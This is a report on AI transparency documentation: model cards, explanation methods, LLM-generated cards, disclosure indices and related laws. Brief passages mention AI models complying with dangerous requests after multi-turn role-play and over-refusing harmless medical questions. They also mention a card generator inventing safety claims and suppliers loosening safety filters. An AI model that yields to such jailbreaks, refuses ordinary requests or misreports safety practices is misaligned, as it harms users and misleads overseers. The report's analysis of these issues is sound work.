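Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one said they had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it.

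Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the most important features that two methods have in common. If three of the top five match, it is 0.6. Rank agreement also requires the matching features to be in the same positions. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average these pairs had no more than about one of the 11 words in the same position.

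Agreement was better in some other tests. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of a case. When both scored large regions of photographs, their feature agreement was 0.95. Two methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated. The methods also disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on a criminal justice dataset with seven.

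In another part of the study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They often chose a method because of its theory or because it was recent or popular. Fourteen of them had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used a personal rule of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to do so, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, which is 12 of only 14 people.

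*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that many of the reported conflicts are between methods that compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then that they treat missing features alike. A disagreement is informative only if the methods pass both checks. This is good advice for specialists, but a deployer that receives a single chart from a supplier rarely has the settings needed to make these checks.

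Using one method throughout doesn't solve the problem. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of flood detection from radar images, points out that the same method can give different explanations when the replacement values change, and that methods can agree and all be wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one method to different models and finds that models with matching predictions can have different SHAP explanations. A supplier that switches to a new kind of model could therefore change the reasons given to refused applicants without changing any decisions.

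*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the training was designed to produce it. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a supplier can build a model whose explanations mislead.

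### What people do with explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps only if its reader understands it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each received census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and either InterpretML or SHAP. The researchers had built common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average for the whole dataset, which made predicted income spike at that age.

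The participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four noticed the false ages. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A later survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant, and 54.6% did not understand the chart at all. About half of the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features seem the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants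 considered the model ready, though those with more machine learning experience were more cautious.

In one study, people read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's. This favours using models that are readable in themselves over explaining a model afterwards, but three of the study's six authors also develop InterpretML. The researchers had registered their planned comparisons in advance, which limits their freedom to pick favourable results. The two tools also explained different models, though these were almost equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

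The participants were specialists, unlike many of the people who act on a model's output. Kaur (2024) later wrote that several studies had found misuse and excessive trust among both practitioners and ordinary users. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right. A supplier that answers the FactSheet's question about human validation with a user satisfaction survey would miss this problem. It would have to measure whether users catch more of the model's errors with the explanation than without it.

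*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

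However, incorrect explanations can do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which they made people, particularly non-experts, classify cases less accurately. Most of these experiments used images, where people can often see that something is wrong, whereas a loan officer can't tell that by looking at a column of SHAP values.

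## How the documents are written, updated and read

Data scientists often develop a model in a computational notebook, a file that mixes blocks of code with their results and comments. The notebook already contains much of what belongs in a model card, such as which records the data scientist removed and which settings worked best. To write the card, someone has to find these facts, decide which matter to outsiders and explain them without jargon.

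This takes time that many teams would rather spend on other work. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, write that teams often sacrifice documentation to concerns that seem more pressing, such as getting to market quickly. In their sample of cards from Hugging Face, the platform's staff had written at least four on behalf of the models' creators. The researchers later recruited 16 data scientists who had all shared a model with other people, and four had never written documentation for users.

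### A tool that links the card to the code

Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML that displays the sections of a model card beside the notebook while the developer works. Pointing at a heading shows a description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. If the developer exports the card with empty sections, DocML points them out but doesn't require the developer to fill them in. The card's text stays in the notebook, which makes the card and the developer's notes less likely to become inconsistent.

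DocML also labels each block of code with its stage of the work, such as data cleaning or model evaluation, based on the functions the code uses. The developer can correct these labels. Someone checking the card's account of data cleaning can then go straight to the relevant code. Regulators often require this kind of link, called traceability, for safety-critical software.

To test the tool, Bhat and colleagues split the 16 data scientists at random into two groups of eight. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card, but nobody was told that the card contradicted the notebook in three places. The participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and document it.

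| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who added ethical considerations | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| People who left the card and the notebook's comments inconsistent in the first task | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Planted contradictions fixed | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The first row is weak evidence. Even if DocML made no difference, all three people who wrote about ethics would be in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of them also did not have the tool until the end of the second task. What they wrote was still useful. Two noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third described the model's possible effects on two groups of people.

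The last row is more disappointing, because links between text and code ought to make contradictions easier to find. Bhat and colleagues caution that their study could not measure the effect of the prompts well, since they had just reminded both groups what a model card should contain. In ordinary work, the prompts might help more because people would have no other reminder, or less because people learn to ignore them.

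### Cards written by language models

Google's Model Card Toolkit could fill in only what developers had already stored as structured records, whereas a language model can also use papers and code. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents MCGenie, which generates model cards from the files in a model's online repository. These include configuration files (which record settings such as the model's size), tokenizer files (which govern how it splits up text) and any example code. MCGenie also uses the research paper if there is one, but not the model's parameters.

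Gemini 2.5 Pro receives all these files with a single prompt and a template of 11 sections. Nine sections come from the 2018 proposal, and the other two cover how to use the model and what hardware it needs. The prompt requires Gemini to cite a file for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files don't help. Gemini produces the whole card at once, and MCGenie has no step for checking the result.

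Toma and colleagues withheld the original cards of 48 popular models and checked the new cards after they were written. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 to settle disagreements. They found no errors in 26 cards and between one and three faulty sections, out of 34, in each of the other 22.

About 60% of the errors misreported a source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were plausible guesses, such as a language specialisation inferred from the model's name. In the rest, the judges could not confirm a citation, sometimes only because Toma and colleagues had removed or shortened the file.

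The real error rate could be higher or lower because Gemini was judging its own work, the judges had access only to the files that each card cited, and no person confirmed their judgments. The 48 models also came from well-documented projects with long original cards. A generator would have less information to work with for an obscure model with no card, which is where it would be most useful.

Zhang, Li and colleagues published a much larger test, *MetaGAI*, in April 2026. From 15,727 candidates, they kept 2,541 cases in which a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page all described the same model or dataset. Language models also wrote the reference cards. One picked out relevant passages, three small ones wrote drafts, and two larger ones each checked the drafts against the sources and merged them. Two human annotators rated a sample of the merged cards about 4.1 out of 5 on average,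 compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts.

The models under test received only the paper. Zhang and colleagues measured completeness as the share of fields filled in on the reference card that the model also filled in. Three other language models graded the quality of a sample of 500 cards. The table gives some of the results for model cards.

| Model | Quality (1 to 5) | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|
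| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.28 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.03 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.94 | 73% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.23 | 13% |

A buyer who looked only at quality would rate GPT-5 Mini highly, although it left nearly four fifths of the fields empty. Qwen's lead may be partly due to the test's design, because the same model had selected the passages for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges.

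Qwen still missed about a fifth of the fields, and giving it the code repository and Hugging Face page as well made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it has trouble finding details scattered through long documents. Newer, stronger models may do better. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

### Who thinks about the limitations?

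Writing the documents by hand may prompt developers to reconsider their work, which was an aim of "Datasheets for Datasets". A developer who has to describe where a model fails may realise that nobody has tried it on, say, handwritten forms, and then test it. A tool that generates the document automatically can only summarise tests that have already been run.

Generators also do worst on the limitations. On MetaGAI, models filled in more than 70% of the fields for basic model details but fewer than half of those for ethical considerations. MCGenie left the caveats blank in 12 of its 48 cards, while only 3 of the originals lacked them. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 repositories that had one, MCGenie produced no recommendations for 20 of those repositories.

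Invented text is worse than a blank, because a blank shows the reader that something is missing. Toma and colleagues found invented text in the output of their other tool, MCTidy, which is only supposed to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. It added unsupported material to the ethics section of 15 of the 48 cards. In ten of these, it copied in the template's description of what the section should contain. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices, so a reader would credit the supplier with precautions it had not claimed to take.

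However, many developers don't think through this section themselves. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the risk text was copied word for word from other cards. Software that drafts the section would therefore often replace copied text rather than a developer's careful thought.

The tool RiskRAG lists a model's risks by finding about ten cards for similar models, adding reports of real incidents, and using GPT-4o to adapt the risks to the model in question. It then ranks the risks by how many likely uses they affect and whether they have already caused harm. The original card for Google's text generator flan-t5-large mentioned biased training data and harmful content. RiskRAG added other risks, including misinformation and unsupported languages.

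In a test on popular models, this method recovered about 75% of the risks that developers had listed. Only about 20% of the risks it proposed matched one on the developers' lists, partly because those lists were incomplete. The proposed risks could remind a developer what to test. But they describe what has gone wrong with similar models, so if a supplier publishes them without testing, the buyer learns little about the supplier's own model. It is plausible that developers discover more faults when they write the section themselves, but none of these studies tested this.

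### Records that software can read

A program can't easily search thousands of cards written in free prose. On Hugging Face, a card can therefore begin with metadata, a block of labelled fields for facts such as the licence, language and training datasets. Many models are fine-tuned, meaning that an existing model was trained further for a narrower purpose, so one field names that existing model, called the base model.

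Software can use this field to trace a fine-tuned model to its base model, then to that model's own base, and so on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses such links to draw family trees of models. If researchers discover a flaw in a base model, a deployer can check whether its own model descends from that one. The trace stops wherever an owner leaves the field empty, and Toma and colleagues found that not all cards clearly name the base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also reports that about a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card.

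SPDX and CycloneDX serve a similar purpose for whole products. Both are formats for a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program, and now cover AI. SPDX has an AI profile with fields for a model's type, limitations and performance metrics, and can link a model to its training and test data. CycloneDX can include a model card in the inventory, which can give results for separate slices of the data. A company that keeps such records can find every product that contains a particular model, or automatically reject models without a licence.

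Software can check that the limitations field is filled in, but not that its contents are true. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points to learnware as a possible complement, which pairs a model with a specification computed from its behaviour. A program could then match models to a user's needs without relying only on the supplier's description.

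### How a card goes out of date

A card describes a model at one moment, and the supplier may retrain the model the next week. Retraining would require a new document under the FactSheet version rule, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing a new version. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model can keep the exact files and the card that came with them, but one that uses a model over the internet often can't tell whether it has changed.

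Old documents can also mislead the writers of new ones. The paper for OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3 gives the input as 80 frequency bands, but the model's configuration file specifies 128. MCGenie took the figure from the paper, so its model card was wrong even though it cited the paper correctly.

The system prompt can change a product's behaviour even when the model stays the same. For example, one system prompt led Claude Mythos 5.1 to deny the moon landing. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) therefore proposes prompt cards, which document an application's prompts and appear in its user interface. The supplier's card can't cover a prompt the deployer wrote, so the deployer has to test and document it.

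Changes to safeguards are even harder for a deployer to see. If a supplier loosened a filter like the one that protected Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's stress test, the system card could greatly understate the attack success rate, even though the model's name and parameters stayed the same. A sensible precaution is to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly and after any change the supplier announces.

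### What readers get from the documents

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested a standard card on 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The card described a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not work out what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one thought the training dataset was the model. The analysts also had to combine information from two cards, because the model was a fine-tuned version of another.

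The analysts then tried an interactive card with a short summary, definitions, warnings about small groups and a box for entering their own sentences. Eighteen of them found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. But they had all seen the standard card first and received a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The summary, definitions and warnings would also work on an ordinary page.

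Neither version helped readers much with ethics or misuse. One analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another took "bias" to mean that a model fits its training data too closely, and did not connect it with discrimination. A supplier can fill in every section of the template and still leave such readers unaware of a serious risk.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public wrote emails for or against a proposed AI system. Each person used either a full impact assessment or a short card with the main risks and benefits. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The experiment did not test whether they reached the right decision.

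Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts understood a short model card better than a long one, but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short one. A supplier might see that as a reason to publish the long one, but lower trust is better for readers if the AI doesn't deserve more.

The best evidence that documentation affects choices comes from Rao and colleagues. They asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two similar models for media industry tasks, and compared the effects of ordinary model cards and RiskRAG reports. The reports led people to decide more cautiously and give better reasons. In an earlier part of the study, 74% of 50 developers preferred a RiskRAG report to the original card when they had to argue for using a model in hiring. But more caution is not always better, since the risks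 that RiskRAG added came from other models and past incidents. Buyers might also avoid a supplier that lists its risks in full and choose one that leaves them out.

Other evidence is weaker. Practitioners in a pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) preferred reorganised cards to the originals, but the pilot did not establish that the new cards improved their work. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a median of 451 words for the cards of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, whereas *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives 238 for cards overall. This difference may arise because good cards attract users, or because popular models have larger teams to write them. Researchers examined this question more directly by adding cards to 42 models.

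### One document or several

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that no single report can serve every reader. Investors want to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society and the economy, and civil society groups about harm to people. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to decide who each report is for, include what would affect that reader's decisions, and publish on a regular schedule in a consistent format.

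Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and other public reports. Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the Partnership. They disclose both connections, and their article promotes the draft. Their basic point still fits what Crisan and colleagues saw, since a card that suits an engineer can leave an analyst unsure what the model does.

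However, separate documents give the supplier more to keep up to date, and it could reassure investors in one while warning engineers in another. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) avoids much of this by generating a research view and a summary from the same test records, so a correction to a test result appears in both. If the records don't include the prompts from a test, the research view lists the missing fields, while the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The people interviewed about the design generally liked it, and one called the time it saved "huge".

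## What suppliers fill in and what they leave out

Hugging Face hosts enough model cards for researchers to count which sections developers fill in. In October 2022 it held 74,970 model repositories, the online folders that contain a model's files. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) reported in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of these repositories (42.8%) had a card, and that those with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. On average, a model with a card therefore had about 13 times as many downloads as one without.

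Liang and colleagues searched the cards for key words to see which sections each one contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few said how well it worked or where it failed. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling. About 85% of the environmental sections came from two tools that build a model and fill in part of its card automatically.

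Many of the sections that did exist contained little. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Their method may have missed results that developers gave only in tables. Most of the results they found covered a whole test set, not separate groups. Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed weaknesses in the data and 27.2% weaknesses in the model. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. Such a disclaimer protects the developer, but a deployer can't learn from it which inputs cause errors.

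### Adding cards to 42 models

To test whether cards attract users, Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads but had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

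| Batch | Models given a card | Change in downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4% over the first batch's period and did not change significantly over the second's, so the cards made no visible difference in the first batch and a large one in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they uploaded the batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within the three weeks after each upload, and the comparison downloads covered the same periods. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the rise. The experiment gives suppliers some reason to hope that a card will bring them users, but it did not test whether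 those users chose a more suitable model.

### Later counts

Disclosure rates depend heavily on which models researchers include. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models. Suppliers disclosed the training datasets for only 14% of them and gave information on bias for 18%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers only the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about 75% had some content on safety.

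Among those 500 models, the number of downloads did not predict how much information a card gave about safety and acceptable use. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. This is compatible with the finding that the 100 most downloaded models had fuller cards than average in 2022, since nearly all of these 500 were popular models from established developers.

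*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) uses software to extract bills of materials from the repository records of 97,940 models and scores each for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, but the part that covers model-card documentation averaged only 20.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and distinguished detailed information from a bare mention. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and 60% addressed bias, often superficially. Over 80% had nothing on how people can understand the way the model reaches its outputs (interpretability). The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A keyword search can miss unusual names,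 so some of the low rates for 2022 may be underestimates.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compiled 43 requirements from AI ethics guidelines, documentation templates and existing cards, then checked ten real cards against them. Earlier studies had praised five of these cards, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards together met 13 of the requirements and the trending ones 11. All ten described the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none covered explainability and hardly any covered fairness. The FactSheet template covers about 24 of the 43 requirements and the original model card template about 20, so developers leave out much that even the templates include. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each gap is, and some requirements, such as procedures for liability claims, suit a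 company's policies better than a model's card.

Popular cards are often most helpful to programmers. *Learning From the Best* reports that 17 of 18 popular cards contained example code, while 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

### Agents without their own cards

Many companies build agents on another supplier's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields of public information for each. It counts only documents about the agent itself, so if a company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic's system card for the model isn't counted. The safety fields cover things like safety tests, known incidents and whether the agent runs in a sandbox. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields.

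Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 25 of the 30 developers' entries had no internal safety results and 23 had no results from outside testers. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that many developers focus on the underlying language model's safety and disclose little or nothing about the agent itself. Testing that model can't show, for example, whether an agent asks for approval before spending a customer's money.

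An empty field does not prove that the developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. A deployer could ask the supplier for the missing results and, if it refuses, run its own tests.

### Thirteen companies and a hundred indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on their main models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. The average score was 41. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66.

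The companies were much more open about what their models can do than about evidence that would let a reader judge those claims.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---:|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

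The last row affects how to read the first. If the supplier doesn't disclose the overlap, a buyer can't estimate how much of a score comes from questions that were in the training data.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points from 2024. Most of this fall comes from changes to the index rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The 2025 edition added four companies that all scored poorly, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer improved.

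Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Of the 19 that the researchers approached in 2024, 14 submitted reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) gives better evidence of a decline because it applies the same 24 criteria to successive models from the same families. The criteria cover what suppliers disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. DeepSeek scored 6 for three releases in a row, then 5, 4 and 3. OLMo, whose developers also publish their training data and code, rose from 15 to 17. A deployer that chose a model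 family for its openness should check that the newest version still comes with the same information.

### Why xAI scores both 80% and 14

xAI tied for last in the Transparency Index with 14 points. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best-documented suppliers, at about 80%. They had scored 50 models automatically, for less than $3 in total. For each topic, a program searched public sources, and three language models labelled the result as detailed, mentioned or absent. The majority decided. Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking these labels against human judgments.

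The two projects looked at documents from different times. The Index scored Grok 3, which was xAI's main model in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the November 2025 Grok 4.1 card, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. Their scoring system, the Atlas, also gives these subjects much more weight.

| Subject | Share of the Atlas score | Points in the Index | xAI's points in the Index |
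|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards | 49% | 15 | 2 |
| Data, computing power and other resources used to build the model | 20% | 34 | 1 |
| How much people use the model, who they are and with what effects | 0% | 12 | 0 |
| Everything else | 31% | 39 | 11 |

A supplier could therefore reach 80% in the Atlas without disclosing anything about its training data, hardware or energy use, but the same omissions would lose it about a third of the points in the Index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that xAI shared no information about the data used to build its models, the models' risks or its steps to reduce those risks. Most of xAI's 14 points came from disclosures such as its terms of use, change log and acceptable use policy.

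The Index also has strict criteria for awarding points. Its earlier editions accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a supplier could earn the point by writing that its language model generates text. The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the supplier specifically trained the model to have. A test counts as reproducible only if the supplier publishes the code and prompts.

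A company can earn a point in the Index without disclosing the fact in question, by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its model, yet Writer scored 100% for usage data. This rule probably explains the score, since Writer said that it lacked such information from its business customers.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they disclosed facts the researchers could not have found in public sources. IBM's 95 points therefore reflect its report to Stanford more than its model card, which does not give separate results for different groups of people. The Atlas uses only public documents, so it is closer to what an ordinary buyer would find. It can still give credit for a long discussion of a test the supplier ran badly.

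Total scores are a poor guide for someone with a specific question. A school choosing a chatbot might look at the Atlas's scores for child safety evaluations, on which the 50 models together lost 116 of a possible 200 points. They lost 148 of 200 on deceptive behaviour. A publisher worried about copyright would learn more from the Index's data indicators, which show that only IBM named its sources of licensed material.

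### What cards omit for people who adapt open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, combine it with other software and release the result. The supplier usually can't monitor or stop these changes, and it ran its safety tests on the original model. The 2026 position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that today's cards don't give such a company the information it needs.

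One complaint is that suppliers tend to give general warnings in safety sections, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without saying what they tested or how the safeguards failed. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request made directly but comply after several turns of role-play. Someone who fine-tunes the model needs to know this to repeat the test afterwards.

The paper also describes a "hidden heritage problem". Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, or use another model to judge its answers, but cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company whose model refuses harmless medical questions may therefore be unable to tell whether the refusals stem from a model the company has never heard of. The base-model field on Hugging Face helps trace only models whose parameters were reused, not those that supplied training text or judged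 answers.

A card also can't forbid a use. Suppliers try to do that with acceptable use policies, but only 21.2% of the 500 popular models have documentation that refers to one. About 61% have permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute a work. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards and licences do not mention it, so someone who downloads the model may never see it. The licence may also override the policy. Meta avoids this conflict by including its policy in the Llama licence.

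To fix these problems, the paper proposes a safety card that records which other models influenced this one, how the supplier trained its safety behaviour, and how the model behaved under realistic misuse. It also proposes a revised Apache licence that includes the use policy. The template makes benchmark scores optional and prioritises a model's origins. This is sensible for fine-tuning, because a score may no longer hold after the model changes, but the record of its origins will. A deployer would still have to test its own version, because a model's origins don't establish how it behaves.

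Critics may object that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform people, as with privacy notices, which few people read. The paper argues in response that model cards serve technically capable readers, and it warns against putting too many items in them. This answer is fair for engineers who fine-tune models, but less so for the analysts in the study by Crisan and colleagues, almost half of whom could not work out from a model's card what the model did.

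The paper's reply on self-reporting is weaker. Suppliers have an incentive to select favourable facts, and the paper argues that this becomes harder when the card, policy and licence have to agree. But the same supplier writes all three and can leave the same fact out of each. Outside audits and checks by hosting platforms, which the paper also recommends, would address the problem more directly. The paper does not test whether its framework reduces misuse and leaves that question to future research.

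### Suppliers' reasons for silence

The largest suppliers often say openly that they are withholding information. Anthropic told the Transparency Index that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged not disclosing information for 30 and gave specific reasons for some. It argued that exact figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with details of the model's design and data.

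This concern is plausible, since a rival could use such figures to avoid expensive experiments. Yet IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, including an estimated cost of $10 million, and still sells AI services. Writer, which does not release its main model's parameters, also disclosed its computing power and costs. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends largely on a company's own priorities. Their comparison doesn't fully resolve Google's concern, because IBM and Writer may have less to lose. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably took the most of it to train. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding error rates by group or known failures, which would do little to help a rival copy the model.

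Suppliers also leave information out because of the risk of lawsuits. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A supplier that lists its sources may give future claimants evidence. Wan and colleagues also point out that publishing risks could increase a company's liability to customers harmed by those risks, whereas publishing capability results helps it sell. A company's silence is understandable, but the public has no reason to accept it, since people with claims against the supplier are among those who most need the information. Disclosure can also help a supplier in court, because published terms of use set out who is responsible for what.

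Google also warned of misuse, saying that details of training data could help attackers poison the data and that technical figures could help them reverse-engineer the model. Some facts deserve protection, such as a working method for getting around a safeguard, but suppliers can often describe a protection without revealing how to defeat it. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the point for it. A supplier could likewise report how often an attack succeeded and keep the successful prompts private, although outsiders then could not repeat the test.

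Google cited the lack of standard methods as a reason for leaving out environmental effects. Figures produced by different methods would be hard to compare, but a supplier can state which method it used. IBM and Writer both reported the energy and water that training consumed.

Documentation also takes staff time. Mamirov and colleagues note that engineers, safety teams and communications teams often work separately, so someone has to gather the facts from all of them. One company that declined to take part in the Index said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

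## Laws and standards that require documentation

The European Union and California now require some AI suppliers to document their models, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. Much of this documentation goes to regulators or business customers, and the public sees only part of it.

| Law | Who must document | Who gets the information | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Suppliers of these models in the EU | Authorities on request, companies that build on the model, and the public (training summary only) | August 2025 |
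| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of systems for uses such as hiring | Authorities and deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public and, for some risks, the state | January 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | The public | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the largest models | The public and the state | January 2027 |

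### General-purpose models in the EU

According to the law firm Kennedys, the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own AI systems), and publish a summary of the content used for training. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that these duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office had to wait a year before enforcing them for new models, and it has to wait two years for models already on the market.

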